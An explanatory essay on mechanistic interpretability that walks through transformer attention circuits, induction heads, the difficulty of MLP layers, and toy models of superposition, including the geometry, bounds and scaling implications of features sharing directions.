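# Superposition and monosemantic features: extending circuit analysis from attention to MLP layers

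## Attention circuits and the obstacle of MLP layers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Nobody designs what each weight does, so researchers have to work it out afterwards, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They usually describe what they find as a circuit, a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out some behaviour of the model.

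Early circuit work studied vision models. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended it to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They gave a nearly complete account of some very small transformers, but only after removing the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, one of the two main kinds of layer. They did this partly to simplify the mathematics and partly because they had made little progress in understanding MLP layers. Much of the later research on circuits tries to include these layers in the analysis. The leading explanation of why that is hard is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap. Most attempts to separate them use sparse dictionaries, which are small auxiliary networks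 trained for this purpose.

### The residual stream and virtual weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score, or logit, for each token that might come next. In a transformer, an embedding matrix W_E first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Finally, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at each position into logits. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within one position of the text and attention layers as moving information between positions.

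The residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text, connects the parts of the model. Every layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output back to the vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

Because of this additive structure, the direct effect of each unit in one layer on each unit in any later layer can be computed from the model's weights. If the earlier layer writes to the stream through an output matrix W_O and the later layer reads from it through an input matrix W_I, the product W_I W_O gives these effects. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights, since the model does not store them. Virtual weights leave out indirect effects, where the earlier layer changes something in between and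 that change affects the later layer.

### Reading a one-layer model

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Engineers usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs, so each head contributes a separate term to the residual stream.

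Within a head, the computation at position i goes like this. The head multiplies the residual vector x_j at each position j, up to and including i, by a matrix W_V to get a value vector. It averages the value vectors, using weights A_ij that express how much position i attends to position j. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i. Since W_V and W_O always act one after the other, one can merge them into a single matrix W_OV = W_O W_V, which fixes what the head moves from a token once it attends to it. This is the OV circuit. The attention weights come from a separate calculation:

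A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

W_Q produces a "query" for the current position, W_K produces a "key" for each candidate position, and softmax converts the query's match with each key into positive weights that sum to one. The merged matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is called the QK circuit, and it determines which positions the head takes information from. McCormick (2025) thinks the framework's novelty lies in its treatment of W_O, which he says belongs with the value vectors.

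To see why we can study the two circuits separately, suppose we run the model twice. We record every head's attention pattern on the first run and hold those patterns fixed on the second. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so we can multiply everything out.

With no layers at all, a transformer computes only W_U W_E, a table that maps each token to scores for the next. The best such a model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Add one attention layer and the model becomes a product of three factors: embedding, then the stream plus the heads, then unembedding. Expanding the product gives a sum. Writing t_j for the token at position j, the logits at position i are

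W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

where h runs over heads. Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The path in the first term goes straight through the stream, and every other path passes through exactly one head. The matrices in the sum have a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can look up what the model has learned without running it. A large pair of entries in a head's QK and OV tables corresponds to a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind".

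The team also used the tables to find mistakes the heads make, and found them often. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table relates only the earlier token to the current one, and the OV table relates only the earlier token to the prediction.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's expanded OV table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read through. Single entries also don't show how tokens interact. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a token that draws heavy attention leaves less for the others, and what the head does with one pair of words depends on the rest of the text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in a note but still concluded that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in one-layer models.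 That conclusion seems a little strong, but the achievement is real, since these models' parameters at least have a meaning in terms of tokens.

### An induction head at work

With two attention layers, heads can build on one another. In such models the 2021 team made its best-known discovery, the induction head, which is an attention head that continues repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", which an induction head continues with "sat on the mat".

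In this example, each word is one token. In the first layer, a "previous token head" attends from every position to the token just before it. At the position of "sat", it copies information about "cat" into the residual stream. In the second layer, at the second "cat", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys use the information copied by the previous token head, so the query for "cat" matches the key at "sat", which came just after the first "cat". The head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token, "sat". Once "sat" has been added, the same steps lead to "on" and then to the rest of the phrase.

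K-composition is the use of one attention head's output in a later head's key. It requires at least two attention layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the second occurrence of a token and the token to copy initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to supply this shared information.

Elhage and colleagues checked the account in two ways. First, they fed the model a repeating sequence of random tokens, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in the induction heads this was true for both the matching and copying steps. A software bug had made one diagram in the paper wrong. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads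 also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is somewhat more complicated than the minimal account, though the link to the previous token head remains.

It was less clear how much induction heads explain in full-sized models. Olsson and colleagues proposed that they account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models with MLP layers. Later experiments support part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads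 had little effect.

The mechanism of induction heads still holds up, but they now look like a minor factor in learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them across 12 models with "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when heads were disabled at random. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy much more. Part of the disagreement with the 2022 paper comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues tracked the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token, and on that measure induction heads matter more in all but the smaller models. Yin and Steinhardt also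 found that many function vector heads start out in training as induction heads.

### Where the expansion stops

An MLP layer is easy to write down:

m(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

The matrix W_in turns the residual vector x into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function f acts on each number in this vector separately, and W_out maps the result back to the length of x. Each number in the long vector is the activation of one neuron. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-style models often use GeLU, a similar but smoother function.

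Up to the point where f applies, the path expansion works as before. In a one-layer model with an MLP layer after the attention layer, the input to the neurons at position i is

W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_in W_OV^h W_E t_j

which again lists, token by token and head by head, what pushes each neuron up or down. The trouble comes with f. Suppose the direct path contributes 3 to some neuron and an attention head contributes −2. ReLU of the total is 1. Apply ReLU to the contributions separately and they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The head's effect on the output was to remove 2, but had the direct path contributed nothing, the head's effect would have been zero. No path has a contribution of its own any more, and so the output does not split into a sum with one term per path.

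One can still analyse the two sides of the nonlinearity. A LessWrong tutorial, *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, splits the OV circuit into two matrices, one from tokens to neurons (W_in W_OV W_E) and one from neurons to logits (W_U W_out), but leaves the QK circuit whole. The tutorial applies this to a one-layer transformer with 128 neurons that adds two numbers. The neurons' inputs vary periodically with the numbers being added, which suggested an algorithm that uses trigonometric functions, similar to one Neel Nanda earlier found in a model doing modular addition.

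A ReLU layer's nonlinearity can be frozen, as attention patterns can, by recording which neurons are above zero on a given input and holding that record fixed. The layer is then linear for that input. But the record helps explain the computation only if we can say what it means for a particular neuron to be on, so the analysis depends on whether the neurons are interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) drew the same conclusion about a one-layer transformer with a ReLU MLP layer, which it called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

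Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this analysis left out much of the model. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the four attention matrices contain about 4d² weights across all heads, while W_in and W_out contain 4d² each. Many attention heads also take input from MLP layers or pass output to them, so even the remaining third can't be fully understood on its own. They wrote that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, "which we've had limited success finding". The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, many of which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

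The researchers had expected MLP neurons to be easier to interpret. An MLP layer has more dimensions than the residual stream, information can bypass the layer, and its activation function should encourage neurons that each represent a single feature.

### Neurons, features and directions

That last expectation rests on a difference between MLP activations and the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it only through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust all those matrices to compensate, and get a model with entirely different coordinates but exactly the same outputs. The architecture gives no reason to think that the 40th number in the stream represents anything in particular. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. In an MLP layer, the function f acts on one coordinate at a time, so rotating the vector before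 f and rotating it back afterwards generally changes the result. This makes the coordinate axes special, and it at least makes sense to ask what a single one represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generally reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. They add that a privileged basis encourages interpretable neurons but doesn't guarantee them.

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, although in theory all axes should be alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model and ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes. They then suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. When they inserted random rotations between the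 stream and the layers during training, the oversized coordinates disappeared and the model performed just as well. The special axes therefore look like a side effect of training, and the experiments give no evidence that they are a good place to look for meaningful features.

In MLP layers, it is legitimate to study single axes, or neurons, but they typically respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. The observation predates transformers. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* traces it to work on vision models, including a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations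 of neurons. The essay distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one theory of why it occurs.

Researchers usually call the things that a neuron mixes "features", but the term is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in 2022. If a feature is any function of the input, then an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" counts as one. If a feature must be a property that humans understand, then the term excludes, say, an unknown chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. In practice, most researchers mean a property of the input that the network itself represents, and leave open how to tell whether the network represents it.

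They also tend to assume something about the form of the representation. Think of the activations at one point in a network as a point in activation space, a space with one axis for each stored number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature k has a fixed direction d_k in this space, the strength a_k of the feature is the length along that direction, and features that are present together simply add:

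activation vector = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

The classic example of features as directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Under the hypothesis, activations are a linear function of the features, but the features need not be linear functions of the text, and almost certainly are not. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect linear representations. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs before it applies its nonlinearity, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature represented nonlinearly would take further layers to recover. None of this proves the hypothesis, and some features have since turned out to need more than one direction.

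If the hypothesis is roughly right, it helps explain why some neurons are polysemantic. Each neuron is one axis of the activation space, but features may point in directions between the axes. A neuron would then respond to every feature whose direction has a positive component along its axis, so researchers would do better to look for feature directions than to interpret individual neurons.

If there were no more features than the residual stream has dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and reading one would never disturb another. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that the stream has this much room. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and so do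 the neurons that have yet to read from it. They also saw hints that some neurons free up space by erasing what they read, with output weights that point roughly opposite to their input weights. The number of neurons is only a rough guide to the number of features, since neurons may duplicate one another, work together on a single feature or stay silent on most text. But if the layers send more than d distinct features through a stream with d dimensions, some of the features' directions have to overlap, because only d directions can all be at right angles to each other.

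## Why features come to share directions

A network with more features to store than dimensions can leave some features out or let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied both outcomes in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks small enough for a reader to inspect every weight, on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they knew which features the networks had to store.

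### Storing features and reading them back

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is active with probability p. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is zero. The smaller p is, the sparser the features. The model squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

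Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i. The vector h therefore combines the active features just as the linear representation hypothesis describes. To read the features back, the transposed matrix Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction. The bias b adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU acts on it. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

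where the importance I_i fixes how much a mistake about feature i counts. In a real network, importance would reflect how much a feature helps with the task. A detector for floppy ears is worth a lot to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

Written out for a single feature, the reading is

x′_i = ReLU( |W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with W_i.

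Without the ReLU, superposition would never pay. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result about linear networks to show that the loss would then behave like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second sum grows with every overlap between feature directions, positive or negative, and always cancels the gain from storing an extra feature. The best linear model therefore stores the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest.

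The ReLU makes some overlaps harmless. Suppose only feature j is active, so the reading for feature i should be zero. If the two directions point away from each other, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If they overlap slightly in the positive direction, a small negative bias can push the reading below zero so that the ReLU removes it too, but the bias also lowers feature i's reading by the same amount when feature i is active. When both features are active, each still distorts the other's reading. Sparse features are rarely active together, so the ReLU can remove most of their interference.

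### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two independent, equally important features and a single dimension, so W consists of two numbers.

The two features can share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the two readings are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, the readings are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If the features are active at 0.7 and 0.2, then h = 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is off by 0.2, the smaller of the two values, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the squared error averages 1/3 when both features are active. Both are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

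The other option is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. The model then reconstructs that feature perfectly but has no information about the second. Its best output for the second feature is the mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected loss is then the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss than a dedicated dimension when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which holds for p below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with a dedicated dimension. If both features are always active, the loss is 0.33 with sharing and only 0.08 with a dedicated dimension. For small p, the loss from sharing shrinks with p², while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only with p, which is the basic reason sparse features end up sharing directions.

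The exact threshold depends on how the features are distributed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, works through the same example with features that are either 0 or 1. The expected error is then 2p² from sharing and p from dropping a feature if the model guesses zero for it, so the threshold is 1/2. (If the model may guess the mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3.) The survey also shows that how well the features can be recovered depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads them back. With opposite directions, the ReLU decoder explains nearly all of each feature's variance as p becomes small, but the best linear decoder explains only half of it, however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a network has failed to store a feature.

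A third option is to store the sum of the two features and estimate each as half of it. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as with a dedicated dimension. Without a bias, storing the sum gives a lower loss than a dedicated dimension, because the model can then only output zero for a feature it has dropped. Shi and colleagues mention that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the 2022 paper, found this "confused feature" solution in the bias-free model when both features are important and frequently active.

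### Pairs, pentagons and fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature model while changing how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. The model always either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it opposite the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. Each arrangement has its own formula for the loss, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross, as they do at 4/7 in the calculation above. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

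Larger models follow the same pattern but with more possible arrangements. A model with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stores only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features are always active. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, the model stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31, which a negative bias has to cancel. Directions that are not neighbours have an overlap of −0.81, which the ReLU removes without needing a bias. In a model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions before the most important ones did as sparsity increased.

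To describe how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension.

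In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the measured values of D cluster at a few fractions rather than falling smoothly as the features become sparser: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a shape called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another would spread out over a sphere. The resemblance makes sense because, once the number of stored features is fixed, the model is placing points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. The features also tend to split into small groups at right angles to one another, so features in different groups don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a pair.

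It is doubtful how much of this geometry carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably depended partly on their particular model. Making one feature of a pentagon rarer first distorts the pentagon. When that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapses into two pairs that leave it out. The geometry also depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, with a quadratic loss, in which one large block of overlapping features replaces the small shapes. Features in that model share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much a quantity consists of rare large values, so sparse features easily exceed 3. The polygons may therefore be specific to one model, but the link between sparsity and sharing appears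 in both.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) later proved bounds on the benefit of sharing directions. They replaced the ReLU with a power such as the cube, dropped the bias and let features be negative as well as positive. In this model, features at right angles can reduce the error by at most an amount proportional to pm. With a cubic activation, at least m³ features and p below about 1/m³, overlapping features can reduce it by an amount proportional to pm³.

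### Features that occur together

The results so far assume that features are active independently. This assumption fails for text, since a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

Elhage and colleagues created pairs of features that were always active together. Where there was room, the models stored the two features in a pair at right angles, which avoided interference every time they were active. Where there was less room, the models placed them side by side. In the tightest cases they merged the pair into a single direction for the sum, like the "confused" solution above. Features that were never active together tended to end up opposite each other, where the ReLU removes all of their interference. In a model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles to one another, although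 the two sets together had twice as many features as the model had dimensions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tried the same architecture on correlations from real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words left in a collection of Wikipedia articles after removing words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a chunk of text. Because they knew all the features in advance, they could check how each was stored.

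Interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct in this data. The word "Beatles" is an extreme case. The model barely recovered it when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the test passages that mentioned the Beatles, the surrounding words improved the reading. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

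The twelve months formed a circle in the model's space, because each month tends to occur in text with its neighbours in the calendar. Other words clustered by meaning. Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models. The standard account, in which a network spreads its features as far apart as possible, predicts neither. Prieto and colleagues found the clusters mainly in models with few dimensions and in models trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small. They attribute this to the size of the weights required. A model that uses the ReLU to filter out interference needs a direction of length about one for every feature, so the total squared length grows with the number of features, n. If the data vary mainly within an m-dimensional subspace, projecting onto that subspace requires a total squared length of only m.

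I think this is an important but partial correction to the 2022 picture, because the same models also rely on filtering. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words well enough to meet the study's threshold, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

Prieto and colleagues also warn against treating every geometric pattern as a sign of superposition. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, and its representations of the cities formed a map of the country. No two cities appeared together more often than chance would predict. The network had stored two quantities, roughly latitude and longitude, because the task required them.

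### Why there is so much room

Five features can fit into two dimensions when their directions form a pentagon, but those directions overlap heavily. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more features with much smaller overlaps.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is a sum of m small terms, about half of them positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, or 0.01 when m is 10,000. The chance that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), which is 2e⁻⁵⁰ for m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. One can therefore choose about e²⁵ random directions, some 70 billion, before expecting any two to be less than about 84° apart.

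The Welch bound, from 1974, limits how small the overlaps can be. Among n unit vectors in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. Only about m²/2 vectors can meet this bound at once, so fitting exponentially many requires allowing larger overlaps.

A model needs room for its feature directions, but it must also be able to recover the features when several are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three directions 120° apart in a plane, representing red, green and blue. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three primaries are ever present,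 each point corresponds to only one colour.

Compressed sensing studies when a sparse list of numbers can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. Suppose a list has n entries, of which at most k are non-zero. A suitable set of about k log(n/k) linear measurements is enough to recover the list exactly, provided the decoder can search for the sparsest list that fits. Leaving constants aside, a million features with at most 50 active at once would need about 500 dimensions.

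Recovery is harder in a neural network, which has to read each feature with a single weighted sum instead of running such a search between layers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls this stricter problem linear compressed sensing and proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for it. As Shi and colleagues summarise the results, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly in proportion to k². The width therefore limits how many features can be active at once, though the total number of possible features can still be exponential in the width.

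A guarantee for every combination of active features is demanding because it must cover cases in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the toy model's own decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with features that are either 0 or 1. If the active features are chosen at random, the decoder can identify up to about m/log n of them, given suitable directions. In the worst case, it can identify only about √m. With m = 10,000 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 features, and again ignoring constants, these limits are about 700 and 100 active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, reaches a similar result for linear decoders, showing that about k log n dimensions suffice with high probability for a given set of k active features.

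These theorems show that large-scale superposition is possible. They concern directions that a mathematician chose well or drew at random, so they don't establish whether training finds such directions or how many features a particular language model stores.

### What interference costs

The small errors caused by overlapping feature directions cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up. To disturb one feature, the attacker slightly changes every feature that overlaps with it, choosing each change so that the errors point the same way. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, vulnerability to this attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues later concluded that shared directions cause such weaknesses in controlled examples, but that their role in ordinary deep networks is unsettled.

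Interference may also help explain neural scaling laws, in which a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, modified the toy model so that some features occur more often than others, and used weight decay to control how many features it stores.

With strong weight decay, the model stores only the most frequent features, and its error comes from the ones it leaves out. The error then falls as the number of dimensions, m, grows, at a rate that depends on the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, for some α above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When Liu and colleagues reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every direction towards length one, the model stored all the features and the error came from their overlaps. The average squared overlap among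 many well-spread directions is about 1/m, so doubling m halves the error. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions and failed only when the frequencies fell off steeply, with α above about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted exponent of −1.

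The good fit only partly supports the explanation. Random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/m on average, so almost any well-spread set of vectors would produce the first measurement. The fitted exponent is stronger evidence, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the loss due to width from the loss due to depth. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the unembedding matrix and omits the intermediate layers, where the difficulty with MLP neurons arises. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter a model's width or the statistics of its features.

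*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns to imitate another. When the learner has to use superposition, its error falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, regardless of the data statistics, and up to ten times faster than without superposition.

The role of weight decay needs more study. Liu and colleagues found that it makes a model drop features when the features are independent, while Prieto and colleagues found that it makes related features share a subspace when the data are correlated words. Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, yet they appear to store far more tokens than they have dimensions. Liu and colleagues say they did not study why.

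### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Superposition became popular as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, and the toy model shows how it can produce them. The version described so far has no neurons in its middle layer because that layer has no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU there, using ten features and five neurons. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons responded to several features, and when features were active 5 to 8% of the time, every neuron did.

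If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. For example, if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both features are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both. The features are still at right angles, so they don't interfere and aren't in superposition. For this reason Shi and colleagues, using a definition from Prieto and colleagues, say that features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover them. Both conditions concern the features' directions, so the choice of axes makes no difference.

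Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initial weights sometimes started two features off on the same neuron. Noise, or a training rule that favours sparse activations, could then keep them there.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) examines neurons that fire for both the financial and the riverside meaning of "bank". Under the usual measures, these neurons count as evidence of superposition, but most of them responded to the word itself, regardless of its meaning. Only a small share seemed to combine separate concepts.

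Superposition can also occur when each feature depends on a single neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The model stores 200 features, each in a single neuron. This would work well because code and romance novels seldom appear in the same passage.

A list of the unrelated things a neuron responds to therefore doesn't show why it responds to them. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

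### What the toy model assumes

The toy model is convincing for the case it covers because the experimenters decided that the input consists of separate features, how many there are, and that each has a single direction. In a real language model, all of this is uncertain, and researchers have to infer it from the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to separate the overlapping features. Some of the assumptions are known to fail in places, since features in text are correlated, some need several dimensions, and others vary along curves.

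The sparsity assumption is easier to defend, since most passages don't mention any given person or subject. But it has to hold for the features the network uses. A feature active on a large share of tokens, such as one for the language of the text, would interfere with others much more often.

The training objective is also artificial. The toy model is trained to reconstruct every input feature, with errors weighted by a fixed importance, while a language model is trained to predict the next token and can discard whatever doesn't help. The toy model also uses the same directions to write and read features. A transformer's layers have separate weights for writing and reading, so they can learn to read a feature along a direction that avoids some of the interference.

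Finally, the first toy model only stores features, while an MLP layer has to compute new features from existing ones, and interference in its inputs can affect the results. Elhage and colleagues began to address this problem with a second toy model, which computes absolute values using shared neurons.

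## Computing with more features than neurons

The residual stream may store more features than it has dimensions, and MLP layers may compute with more features than they have neurons. Researchers call both superposition, but neither implies the other. For example, a stream with 1,000 dimensions could store 10,000 features in overlapping directions while each neuron in the next layer responds to only one feature. The stream would then be in superposition, but each neuron would still have a single meaning. Only the computation would be in superposition if the features arrived on separate axes but the layer had so few neurons that each had to help transform several features.

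The difference between storing features and computing with them matters because circuit analysis stopped making progress when it reached MLP neurons. Computing is also harder than storing, because errors in a computed feature become part of the input to the next layer.

### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested shared computation in a model that has to output the absolute value of each input feature. The features are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1:

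h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. With three features and six neurons, the model learned this solution. The team then gave the model 100 features of steadily declining importance and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. As in the storage models, features shared neurons only once they were sparse enough. The neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while many others combined one heavily weighted feature with weaker ones.

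In one model that shared only a few of its neurons, Elhage and colleagues worked out how the sharing operates. Take a neuron that serves features a and b with input weights 2 and −½:

h = ReLU(2a − ½b)

It adds ½h to the output for a and 2h to the output for b. If b alone is active, at −0.8, then h is 0.4. The output for b is correctly 0.8, and the output for a is 0.2 when it should be zero. If a alone is active, at 0.8, then h is 1.6. The output for a is correct, but the output for b is 3.2 when it should be zero. Equal weights would have produced an error of 0.8 in both cases, so the unequal weights make the error smaller for a and larger for b.

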